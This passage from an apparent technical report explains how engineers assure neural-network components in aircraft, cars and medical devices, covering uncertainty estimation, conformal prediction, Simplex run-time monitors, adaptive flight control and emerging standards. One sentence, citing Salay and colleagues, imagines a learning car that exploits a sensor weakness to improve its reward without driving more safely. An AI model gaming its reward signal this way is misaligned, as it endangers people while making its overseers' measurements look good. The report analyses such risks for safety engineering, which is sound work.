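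Some of that evidence could come from estimating how wrong a network is likely to be on each image. Asaadi and colleagues developed a way to do this for the taxiing network. They start with a *dependability attribute*, a general quality, which in their experiment is reliability. An *assurance property* makes the attribute specific, in this case as the accuracy of the distance estimate. An *assurance measure* then expresses the property as a probability, here the probability distribution of the error.

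To obtain this distribution, they trained a second model, called a Gaussian process, to predict the network's error. It works by similarity, on the principle that the network should make similar errors on similar images. For each image it produces a normal distribution, whose mean is the most likely error and whose standard deviation expresses the uncertainty. The similarity of two images falls as the distance *d* between them grows:

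k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Suppose the model knows the network's error, *e*, on only one image, and that its uncertainty about any other image starts at 1 metre. The general formulas then reduce to

predicted error = k × e

standard deviation = √(1 − k²).

If the known error is 0.5 metres, the predictions are:

| Similarity to the known image | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Chance that the error is under 1 m |
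|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same image) | 0.50 m | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 m | 0.44 m | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 m | 0.99 m | 68% |

The least familiar image has the smallest predicted error, but only because the model has almost no information about it, as the standard deviation shows.

Asaadi and colleagues calculated the distance *d* from the values in one of the network's later layers, compressed into fewer numbers, rather than from raw pixels. They then grouped the images into clusters and picked training samples for the Gaussian process from these clusters.

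The researchers ran the network, which had learned only from clear noon images, on 5,600 clear and overcast noon images. They used 600 of these to train the Gaussian process and tested it on noon images it had not seen. Of the actual errors, 68% fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a normal distribution.

Asaadi and colleagues consider this reasonably accurate, and for typical errors it is. But the model implied that 5% of errors would lie beyond two standard deviations, and 9% did. These large errors matter most for safety.

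The researchers also tested the model on images from fog at noon and from clear weather at 6 pm. The standard deviations were noticeably larger in both than at noon in clear or overcast weather, so a large value could serve as an alarm for unfamiliar conditions. Uncertainty was also high for about the first 350 images of one run in clear weather at noon, and some errors fell outside even the widened range. The predictions for the remaining 850 or so images were good. The researchers suspect that the 600 training samples included too few images like the early ones. If so, the high uncertainty was warranted, and "noon in clear weather" is too coarse a description of what the model had learned.

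The paper lists several limits. It assumes normal distributions and tests only one formula for similarity. Gaussian processes work poorly on data with many dimensions, and the compression could discard something important. The network's layers may also represent two very different images similarly, and the Gaussian process would then report low uncertainty for the wrong reason. The paper measures accuracy but not how errors drift over a sequence of images or how the network reacts to abnormal ones, and it does not yet connect errors in the estimate to the aircraft's position. The larger standard deviations in fog and evening light are encouraging, but they do not show how many bad estimates an alarm would catch.

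### From the estimate to the aircraft

In their later paper, Asaadi and colleagues estimate the probability that the aircraft really is within 2 metres of the centreline. The Gaussian process needed too much computation for images, so they used 280 decision trees instead. They combined the trees' output with the aircraft's likely earlier positions and the network's recent estimates in a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that changes over time. This model also forecasts the next two seconds, roughly how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

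The system translates the probability into a command to continue, slow down or stop. It treats the aircraft as unsafe once the model estimates at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the line. Engineers chose this threshold by judgement, balancing the danger of leaving the runway against the drawbacks of stopping too often. The table compares the model with the original system, which uses only the camera network.

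| Network trained in | Tested in | Real excursions detected: network / model | Safe positions recognised: network / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |
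| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |

The model helped greatly under a midday overcast (fourth row). The network alone missed 99% of the excursions there, and the model caught almost all of them, though it also flagged a fifth of the safe positions. Part of this advantage may come from data. The researchers built the model from about 37,000 images that covered the training conditions of both networks, and so included more varied weather than either network was trained on. In the last row, the model still missed one excursion in five.

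### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not assume that errors are normally distributed. Engineers run the network on, say, 99 calibration images that it did not learn from, and take the 95th smallest error, say 0.8 metres, as the limit. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.8 metres. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors, so conformal prediction would have dealt with the shortfall from 95% to 91%.

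The guarantee holds only on average, though. If nine images in ten show a dry runway and the limit holds for 99% of those, it can hold for only 60% of the wet ones and still reach 95% overall. Zheng and colleagues point to recent bounds that vary with the state of the system, which can narrow this gap where engineers have enough data for each state. But the guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, so it no longer applies if the system meets fog that those images didn't include.

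The same ranking can help detect unfamiliar images. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors that use autoencoders and similar models to score how unusual an input is, then compare that score with those of the calibration images. The evaluation includes airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a score falls in the range of the strangest 1% of calibration images, about 1% of ordinary images will also set it off. At 30 images a second, that means a false alarm roughly every three seconds. Engineers can make the system wait for several strange images before it reacts, but the aircraft may need that time to stop.

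A network may give the right answer for an unfamiliar image, such as one containing a strange cloud, and the wrong answer for an ordinary-looking stretch of runway.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

An estimate of uncertainty makes the aircraft safer only if something acts on it. *ASTM F3269-21*, a standard for aircraft with functions too complex to assure in the usual way, describes run-time assurance as an alternative or a supplement to assurance during design. A safety monitor tracks the complex function, and the system uses the function's output only while certain conditions hold.

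The usual design is called Simplex. Engineers first developed it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). An advanced controller, which may contain a neural network, normally runs the system. If a monitor detects that the system is approaching an unsafe state, it switches control to a much simpler, verified controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), this design is attractive because most of the verification work moves to the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so the advanced controller can remain unverified.

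Engineers have to work out a switching rule for each system. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, pointing 5 degrees off the runway's direction, so that it drifts sideways by about 0.9 metres every second. If the monitor and brakes take one second to respond, and the aircraft then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it drifts 0.9 metres before braking and another 1.5 metres while braking. If the monitor's position estimate can be wrong by up to 1 metre, the switch has to operate while the aircraft still appears to be at least 3.4 metres from the edge. At half the speed, 1.8 metres is enough.

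Zheng and colleagues distinguish switching from shielding, in which the system rejects or changes a single unsafe command but leaves the advanced controller in charge. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design whose fallback controller does not need to be verified in advance, because the system checks at run time that it has a safe way out before it accepts a new command. In a simulated case study, neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands controlled groups of F-16 aircraft, and the researchers proved that the whole design prevented collisions. The proof relies on knowing where the aircraft are, and a network that estimates positions from camera images may get them wrong.

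### The taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) reports a test of these ideas on an aircraft taxiing system. Collins Aerospace led the work, which used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and included Stanford University as a partner. As in the studies by Asaadi and colleagues, a network estimated the centreline's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steered the aircraft.

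Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line without using the network. The preferred one added up velocity readings from GPS. Another used conventional edge and pattern detection to find the painted line, and its estimate could also correct the GPS position. The third added up acceleration measurements and took over only when the other two were unavailable. A separate monitor checked whether the network's images resembled its training data.

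A selector chose the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issued a normal, slow or halt command, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. The slow command shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft did not have to stop on the runway every time its position was in doubt. The developers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software met them.

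The team used poorly trained networks to provoke failures. One, trained only on morning data, had to taxi the aircraft at 4 pm, and another, trained only on afternoon data, had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The demonstration shows that the design can work when a network fails badly, but it included too few runs to show how often it would work. The most awkward question, which Cofer raises, is whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learning-enabled component. They could in this case, because GPS and a painted line offer other ways to find the centre of a runway. But if those were good enough all the time, the aircraft would not need the network. The design is most useful where the simple methods are good enough to prevent an accident but too crude for normal operation.

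A crude monitor that estimates position from accelerometers can cover a short gap in the other measurements, but not a long taxi in fog without GPS. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

### When the monitor is wrong too

The rate of dangerous errors that nobody catches is

rate of errors × probability that the monitor misses an error.

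Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an error goes undetected once in a million hours. Now suppose half of the network's errors involve a wet centreline at dusk and the monitor misses all of those. An error then goes undetected once in 2,000 hours, 500 times as often.

A monitor that uses the network's own calculations is especially likely to have this problem. The Gaussian process calculated similarity from values inside the taxiing network, so it might not distinguish a seam in the concrete from the painted line if the network failed to. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an AI company about its own product, makes the general point that a model's confidence is useful evidence but can miss the same errors the model misses. It also cites research showing that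 uncertainty estimates become less reliable when conditions change, which is when an independent check matters most. GPS has different weaknesses from a camera, so it is a better monitor for a camera-based network than a second analysis of the same image.

Developers also have to measure how often the monitor misses errors. By the 3/n formula, showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 requires it to catch 3,000 network errors in a row. A good network may not make that many errors in any practical test. Developers can get enough errors by using a deliberately bad network, like those in the taxiing demonstration, but these errors may be cruder and easier to detect than a good network's.

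Some failures leave nothing for a monitor to observe. Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor can check only what the system makes visible to it, and that thresholds tuned on test data are not guarantees. If a car's camera network overlooks a pedestrian and no other sensor detects the person, every later part of the system may behave correctly for an empty road, so nothing activates the emergency brakes even though they work. In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath combine monitoring with proofs about the separate parts of a system that relies on such perception. This can establish how accurate the perception must be, but the monitor still needs some sign that the perception has fallen short.

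### Somewhere safe to go

Stopping is a convenient fallback for a taxiing aircraft and is usually possible, though it can be dangerous if another aircraft is about to land on the same runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying and avoid other traffic. Cofer lists collision avoidance and deciding whether to abandon a landing or a take-off among the problems for later work. Abandoning a take-off is safe only while enough runway remains, so a correct alarm that comes two seconds late may be worse than no alarm.

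In cars, the fallback is often a person. The daylight-only detector in the AMLAS guidance relies on the driver to take over when the light fades. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs three seconds to respond travels about 42 metres before taking over. That may be acceptable at dusk, when the light fades gradually, but not when the network suddenly stops detecting someone on a crossing.

False alarms are also a problem. In the test at 11:45 am, the model of Asaadi and colleagues detected 80% of excursions and wrongly flagged 2% of safe positions. If the aircraft were more than 2 metres from the line in only 10 of every 10,000 checks, the model would raise 8 genuine alarms and about 200 false ones, so only one alarm in 26 would be real. If every alarm stopped the aircraft, the airport would soon ban it. Raising the 30% threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the model would miss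 more excursions. Slowing down first, as in the taxiing demonstration, eases the problem because a false alarm then delays the aircraft by a few seconds instead of blocking the runway.

### Three networks instead of one

Paul and colleagues' hypothetical landing system uses redundancy to detect errors. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own network and a filter that blocks abnormal images. The flight management system compares the three results and announces a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second and the aircraft is rolling at 30 metres a second, it travels 30 metres before the announcement.

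This arrangement can reveal a dirty lens or a broken camera. It is much weaker against an error that all three networks share, because they would still agree with one another. The rule as stated would not respond even if two networks shared an error and the third was right. Paul and colleagues describe redundancy as a simple illustration and say other solutions are possible.

The network they use shows how such an error could arise. It learned from 179,327 simulated images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. Its average squared error on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 by day but 15.7 at night. If all three units contain this network, all three become less accurate at night.

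Grosvenor and colleagues note that the nuclear industry regards faults shared by identical copies of software as the main threat to redundant digital controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs. For learned components, different designs may not be enough if the networks are trained on the same images, since even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail together. In the landing system, replacing one of the three cameras with a radio signal or a GPS receiver would probably improve safety more than adding a fourth network.

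## What changes when a component keeps learning, or is a large general-purpose model?

Tests, proofs and safety cases apply to a particular version of a component. DARPA found that existing assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it is in service. The frozen taxiing network fits that assumption, but many other components do not, and some change their behaviour even though their parameters stay the same.

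### Four ways to change after approval

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous updating | a braking controller adjusts its parameters after every stop | the learning rule |
| Periodic retraining | a manufacturer releases a retrained pedestrian detector every month | usually the arrangement of layers |
| New reference data or memory | a sign detector gets a new entry in its library of signs | the parameters |
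| New instructions or examples | an operator adds a paragraph to a language model's instructions | the parameters and the reference data |

When a component updates continuously, engineers never have a finished version to test. Suppose 100 aircraft enter service with the same braking controller, and each controller adjusts itself after every landing. By the first evening there may be 100 different controllers, none of them tested. Engineers can still prove things about the learning rule, such as that it never moves a parameter outside fixed limits. But the rule needs a signal that measures how well the component is doing, and the component may learn to improve the signal instead of its behaviour. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses reward for driving too close to other cars. It could learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is.

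Periodic retraining is easier to control because each release stays the same long enough to test, although test results from one release do not carry over to the next.

Changing a component's reference data can change its answers even when the network stays frozen. Suppose a detector summarises each sign as a single number and picks the nearest entry in its library, where No Entry is 0 and a speed limit is 10. A dirty No Entry sign measures 4, so the detector identifies it correctly. If somebody adds a red advertising disc at 6, the disc becomes the nearest entry and the detector misses the No Entry sign.

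A language model's instructions are part of its input. The model is the same function before and after an operator rewrites them, just as the taxiing network is the same function for every image. But if all the tests used the old instructions, nobody has tested the kind of input the model now receives in service. An operator can cause a similar change by showing the model a few labelled cases before asking about a new one, which works rather like training but doesn't change the weights. Developers can test fixed instructions together with the model, but they can't do this for text that users or retrieved documents add later.

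### Comparing two versions

When programmers patch the alarm's code, a reviewer can read the changed lines, trace them to a requirement and decide which tests to repeat. A reviewer can't do this for a retrained network, and the three-neuron version of the alarm shows why.

| Neuron | Original weights | Original bias | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × distance | −5 | −2 × distance | −10 |
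| Second | −1 × distance | −5 | 2 × distance | −10 |
| Alarm | 1 × First + 1 × Second | 0 | 0.5 × First + 0.5 × Second | 0 |

The new network swaps the two neurons that detect the right and left sides, doubles their totals and halves their effect on the alarm. This changes every weight but leaves the output the same at every distance. The earlier fault in the Left neuron changed only one weight but silenced the alarm for most drifts to the left. We can therefore tell almost nothing about how much the behaviour has changed from the number of changed weights. In a layer of 100 neurons, swapping neurons alone gives about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to write the same network.

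Salay and colleagues call this instability and note that it makes parts of an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse. Developers have to compare what the two versions do on the same inputs, and the comparison covers only those inputs.

### A fighter that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA began testing a heavily modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning in flight. The networks were meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable without any information about what had failed. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe tests in which software froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control over pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll.

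The networks were small, little more than sums of inputs multiplied by weights. Eighty times a second, the system changed each weight *W* by

ΔW = −G × (e × x + L × |e| × W) × Δt,

where *e* measures the error in the aircraft's response, *x* is the input for that weight, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term with *L* pulls the weight back towards zero. NASA capped the weights and installed safety monitors. It also made the networks ignore small errors, up to 120% of those seen when a healthy aircraft manoeuvred in simulation.

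Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best. Pitch control generally improved, but one pilot encountered a roll oscillation in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. The table gives that pilot's ratings for holding position precisely.

| Where the stabilator froze | Without learning | With learning: pitch | With learning: roll |
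|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 degrees from neutral | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 degrees from neutral | 3 | 4 | 4 |

After the initial jolt, the aircraft handled in nearly the same way under all three failures, so the differences in the last column probably came from what the networks had learned. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. Another weight could have compensated if it had moved from −0.15 to −0.50, but it didn't move because the roll errors were too small to trigger an adjustment, even during the oscillation.

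The pilots were learning too. With the networks switched off, one pilot rated the first flight with a frozen stabilator at 5 and a later flight with the same failure at 3 (lower is better). The pilot had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which may also affect what the networks learn. A test with one pilot is therefore weak evidence about how the controller will behave after it has adapted to another.

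A mathematical proof guaranteed that the errors and the weights would stay within bounds, but this did not rule out the oscillation, because an oscillation can stay within bounds and still make an aircraft hard to fly. In a summary of the project, Bosworth reports that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs, so the oscillation apparently did not trigger the monitors.

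Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, tested a redesign that removed an input that closely tracked the learning signal, simplified the thresholds for ignoring errors and made unused weights decay. With the stabilator frozen at neutral, the average rating (lower is better) was 4 without learning, 5 with the first design and 3 with the new one. In one rolling manoeuvre, the largest error in the roll rate fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. This is real progress, but there were very few ratings, and engineers had to redesign the system to achieve it.

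Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. Jacklin divided the aviation software standard of the time into 25 topics and judged only six to be harder for adaptive software, but those six include defining the requirements and planning the tests. Learning can also become harder as a controller improves, because its errors shrink and the learning signal is lost in measurement noise. Engineers may then have to add deliberate disturbances that make the control worse.

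The accepted alternative was gain scheduling, in which engineers store tested settings for each speed and altitude. They can check every setting separately, but they cannot store one for every way an aircraft might be damaged. Draft aviation rules still bar learning in service.

### Approving changes in advance

Under a US law of December 2022, a manufacturer can make significant changes to a medical device without a new application if the changes follow a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved along with the device. For devices that use AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes; an account of how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The tests need acceptance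 criteria fixed in advance. The FDA issued the current edition of these recommendations in August 2025.

The guidance covers both updates that people release and automatic "continuous learning". In practice, the scheme favours modest changes. The law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the agency's 2024 draft for all kinds of devices, under which plans should include "only a few, specific modifications".

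*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under such a plan. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA, whose Fibresolve software helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease, from chest scans. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software falls back on version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

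| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence that neither percentage had fallen by 10 points or more, and version 2 passed. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients and disagreed on ten. Version 2 gained six correct answers overall, so it must have corrected eight of the old version's mistakes and made two new ones. An update that passes can still misdiagnose patients whom the old version would have diagnosed correctly.

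Each updated version is compared with the version that the agency originally authorised. If each version only had to come close to its predecessor, four updates that each lost three points could all be accepted, for a total loss of twelve. Manufacturers who seek approval by comparing a new device with an existing one must also use the existing device as it was before any planned changes were made.

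Take-up is still limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, about 17%, had plans.

The scheme could suit other learning-enabled components that developers retrain and release, but the tests would have to match the risk. Three hundred patients were enough to rule out a 10-point drop, but each new version of Pai's No Entry sign detector would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss. Replaying recorded images makes this practical. But if developers keep choosing versions that do well on the same recordings, the score gradually stops measuring how well the detector will do on new signs.

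### Continual assurance

DARPA calls the general approach continual assurance. Developers provide provisional assurance at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate it while the system operates. The programme's 2017 briefing calls the material for this "conditional evidence" and pairs it with monitors and guards in the running system.

For the taxiing network, the evidence that errors stay within 1 metre might be valid only for one version of the network, at one airport, in daylight and with a clean lens. There must be a way to detect when each of these conditions no longer holds. The briefing set illustrative targets for the programme's last phase: an assurance case with 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence, monitors that use less than 10% of the system's resources, and a thousandfold cut in physical trials.

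*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes work by Denney and colleagues in which counts from operation update the probabilities in a safety case. A simple version estimates the chance of failure as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2).

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the estimated chance of failure is about 0.03%. Suppose the developers then retrain the component, and the new version fails 5 times in its first 500 uses. Combining these with the old tests gives 6/3,502, or about 0.2%. Counting the new version alone gives 6/502, or about 1.2%, seven times as high. The old successes lower the combined estimate even though they came from a different version, so the calculation has to restart, or at least discount the old results, whenever the component changes.

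A computer can act on these probabilities during a mission, but the written argument has to convince people, so Asaadi and colleagues think it makes more sense to revise the argument between missions.

Repeating every test after every change would often be impractical. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, says that a system that must be certified from scratch after each patch cannot keep up with weekly updates. *R-BED* (2026) proposes approvals with an expiry date and a list of events that cancel them. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites ReASSURE, a method that identifies the parts of an assurance case affected by an update and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first.

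Such methods save the most work when a change has limited effects. If the manufacturer fits new brakes to the taxiing aircraft, the evidence about the network's errors remains valid. Retraining the network doesn't affect the evidence about the brakes, but it puts every result about the network's errors in doubt. Continual assurance shows developers what to test again, but it doesn't reduce the work of testing a retrained network.

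### Is a general-purpose model a component?

A large language model produces text in response to text. A vision-language model also accepts images, and a vision-language-action model also outputs movements, such as steering commands or robot arm motions. All of them are clearly learning-enabled, but they are less obviously components, since a component has a stated function and a boundary.

A pedestrian detector has one job, even though nobody can define it in pixels, but a general-purpose model has no single job from which engineers can derive requirements until somebody gives it one. Engineers can do this by narrowing its use. If a car's software always sends the model the same prompt, asking only whether anyone is in the car's path, that use has a requirement and an error rate like any detector's. The component is then the model together with its instructions, reference data and settings,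 and changing any of these creates a new version.

Engineers can state the conditions for the taxiing camera, such as one airport in daylight, and collect images to match, but nobody can do the same for a model that accepts whatever people choose to write. This is the main obstacle, rather than the number of possible inputs, which is far larger for the camera. The number of images the camera could produce has 520,000 digits, while the number of possible texts of 1,000 word fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 4,700 digits.

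End-to-end models also remove the boundaries between components. The safety case for the taxiing aircraft limits the error in its estimated distance from the centreline. A monitor can compare that estimate with GPS, and a proof about the steering can start from it. If a single network converted images directly into steering commands, there would be no estimate to check. Engineers could still test the whole aircraft, but they would have to base the entire safety case on those tests.

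Salay and colleagues objected to end-to-end designs on these grounds in 2017, when end-to-end driving was a recent experimental success. The network's layers cannot replace separately developed units, because training alone determines what each layer does. They add that an end-to-end network can in some cases need exponentially more training data. If a task has three parts with 100 situations each, separate components might learn from 300 examples, while an end-to-end network would face a million combinations.

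End-to-end driving reached ordinary customers in early 2024, when Tesla began distributing version 12 of its driver-assistance software. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. The release shows that such a network can drive, but not how anyone could justify relying on it, which was the objection. Tesla addressed this by requiring drivers to keep watching the road. Salay and colleagues had also warned that drivers who think a system is smarter than it is may stop paying attention and lose the skill to take over, even if nothing in the car malfunctions.

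### Putting an interface around the model

Zheng and colleagues would restore the missing boundary by having the model supply only the explicit description of the scene, while programs that engineers can analyse decide what to do. They want engineers to assure the system around a general-purpose model, and do not expect anyone to verify the model as a whole.

The interface between the model and the conventional software that uses its output needs a contract stating the conditions under which the model will operate and the requirements its output should meet. For a car, the contract might require that in daylight, with a clean lens, the description includes every person within 50 metres and gives each position to within 1 metre. If the conditions do not hold, the output has to be "unknown". A conventional planner would brake for anyone in the car's path and for "unknown", and engineers could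 prove that it does. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The model can propose an action, but the action takes effect only while monitors confirm that the conditions hold. Otherwise a fallback takes over, as in the Simplex design.

The contract would also help with updates. When a manufacturer replaces the model, engineers would show that the new one satisfies the same contract, without redoing the proofs about the planner. Zheng and colleagues add that changed conditions can invalidate a contract before anything dangerous happens. For example, a threshold tuned on summer images may be unreliable in winter even if the car is still driving safely.

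General-purpose models can also help produce tests. TARGET, one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, uses a model to translate traffic regulations into a restricted formal language. Conventional tools then check the result and build driving tests from it. SAFE does something similar with accident reports and sketches of crashes.

### What the interface loses

An interface passes on only what its vocabulary can express. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a person at the kerb is about to step out. If the only words are "waiting" and "crossing", the planner receives "waiting" and the car keeps its speed. Zheng and colleagues recognise this danger and want interfaces to carry probabilities and the evidence behind them. But a richer description is harder to reason about. If it included every glance and gesture that might matter, the planner could become almost as difficult to analyse as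 the model.

An end-to-end network can use such details even if no one has named them. If a developer keeps the network in control for that reason, having it also produce a scene description would not help much, because the steering might not depend on the description. The proofs apply only if the car acts on the description alone, in which case it cannot use anything the description leaves out.

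A contract can also be too weak. If it only limits the share of wrong frames, a detector with scattered errors and an equally accurate one whose errors come in one long run can both satisfy it. An engineer who replaced the first with the second and left the rest of the safety case unchanged would make the car more dangerous while following the procedure.

The hardest part is checking that the description matches the street. A program can confirm that the description has the right format, that no two cars occupy the same space and that the planner's decision follows from it, but it cannot confirm from the description alone that everybody is included. If the model misses a pedestrian, Zheng and colleagues concede, later reasoning may be "formally correct with respect to a world model that is wrong". They accept that tests will remain necessary wherever nobody can prove that the description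 matches the physical world. Those tests have the same limits as tests of any detector. If a model also drafts the contract and the tests, it may leave the same case out of both.

Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, and their examples each cover only part of it. One example, NeuroSymLand, helps a drone choose where to land by turning camera images into statements with probabilities and applying safety rules to them. That decision may require only a short list of facts about the ground, such as whether it is flat and clear of people, but nobody has yet shown which facts a car would need in a crowded street.

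## What do regulators and standards accept?

To sell an aircraft with a learned component, a manufacturer must convince a regulator that it is safe. For conventional aircraft software, both sides can refer to DO-178C. As of December 2026, they have no finished equivalent for machine learning, only a draft standard, proposed European rules and some agreements about individual products. Car makers have more published documents to follow, but these leave the manufacturer to decide how much evidence is enough.

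### Why aviation needed a new standard

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. In its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), the committee reviewed the standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems and concluded that they were not sufficient on their own for machine learning. In a later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE attributed this to the standards' reliance on stated knowledge, readable designs and traceable code.

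*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* compares how European and American regulators have responded. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, are engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. They also describe a problem that arises after training, because developers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on a much smaller computer in the aircraft.

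Suppose the taxiing network's estimates are always within 0.95 metres of the truth during development. If the aircraft's computer represents distances from −20 to 20 metres with only 256 values, rounding adds an error of up to 0.08 metres. The total error can then reach 1.03 metres, which exceeds the 1-metre limit assumed in the proof about the steering.

### The draft standard

The committee responded with the draft ED-324, also called ARP6983. It adds a layer of engineering between designing the whole system and writing the software. This layer covers the machine learning constituent, which is the model together with its data processing. Developers manage the data, train the model, and check that the requirements are right and that the data and the model meet them. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart stay unchanged and still cover the implementation.

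Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, after integrating the software and hardware, engineers have to test whether the implemented model still performs like the trained one, because they can't tell this from the individual pieces.

The first edition will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples. It will also stop at Level C, where the worst effect of a failure is major, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. The hypothetical Level A landing system that Paul and colleagues analysed for the FAA would be outside its scope. The edition will also exclude information security and human factors, on which the committee is preparing separate reports.

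SAE International and EUROCAE justify the limit on criticality as a precaution because the technology is new. The limit also roughly matches what testing can show. Testing with a fleet can show that a component meets the rate allowed for major failures, but not the lower rate allowed for hazardous failures.

Publication has slipped. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Developers can already use the draft, but regulators have no final text to recognise.

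### Learning assurance step by step

The European regulator, EASA, calls its approach learning assurance. In the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it extends development assurance to errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that the result is robust and that it generalises, meaning it works on new inputs.

EASA draws the process as a W by adding a second V, for learning, to the usual V for development. The table applies this process to the taxiing network.

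| Step | What the developers do | For the taxiing network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | state the function, its performance and its conditions | error within 1 m, at one airport, in dry daylight |
| 2. Data | collect, label and check separate sets for training, validation and testing | images from across those conditions, with measured positions |
| 3. Training | choose a design, train it and record how | network layout, random seed, software versions |
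| 4. Model verification | test performance, generalisation and robustness | trials on images kept out of training |
| 5. Implementation | convert the model for the aircraft's computer | fewer digits for each number |
| 6. Integration | check that performance has survived, then test the system | the same trials again, then taxiing |

The conditions in step 1 form the operational design domain (ODD). EASA distinguishes the constituent's ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, but Werner and colleagues found no further guidance on how to specify either. They devised a table-based language for defining both and tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others written for the same task.

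Detail matters because a list of separate ranges can hide missing combinations. Suppose the taxiing network's ODD allows any visibility above 1 kilometre and any sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. Its developers might have thousands of images taken in mist and thousands taken with a low sun, but none with both. Each range would look well covered, even though nobody had tested the network in both conditions together.

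In step 2, developers have to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and check the data against that definition. They also document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the version on the aircraft. These records help investigators trace the cause of an error.

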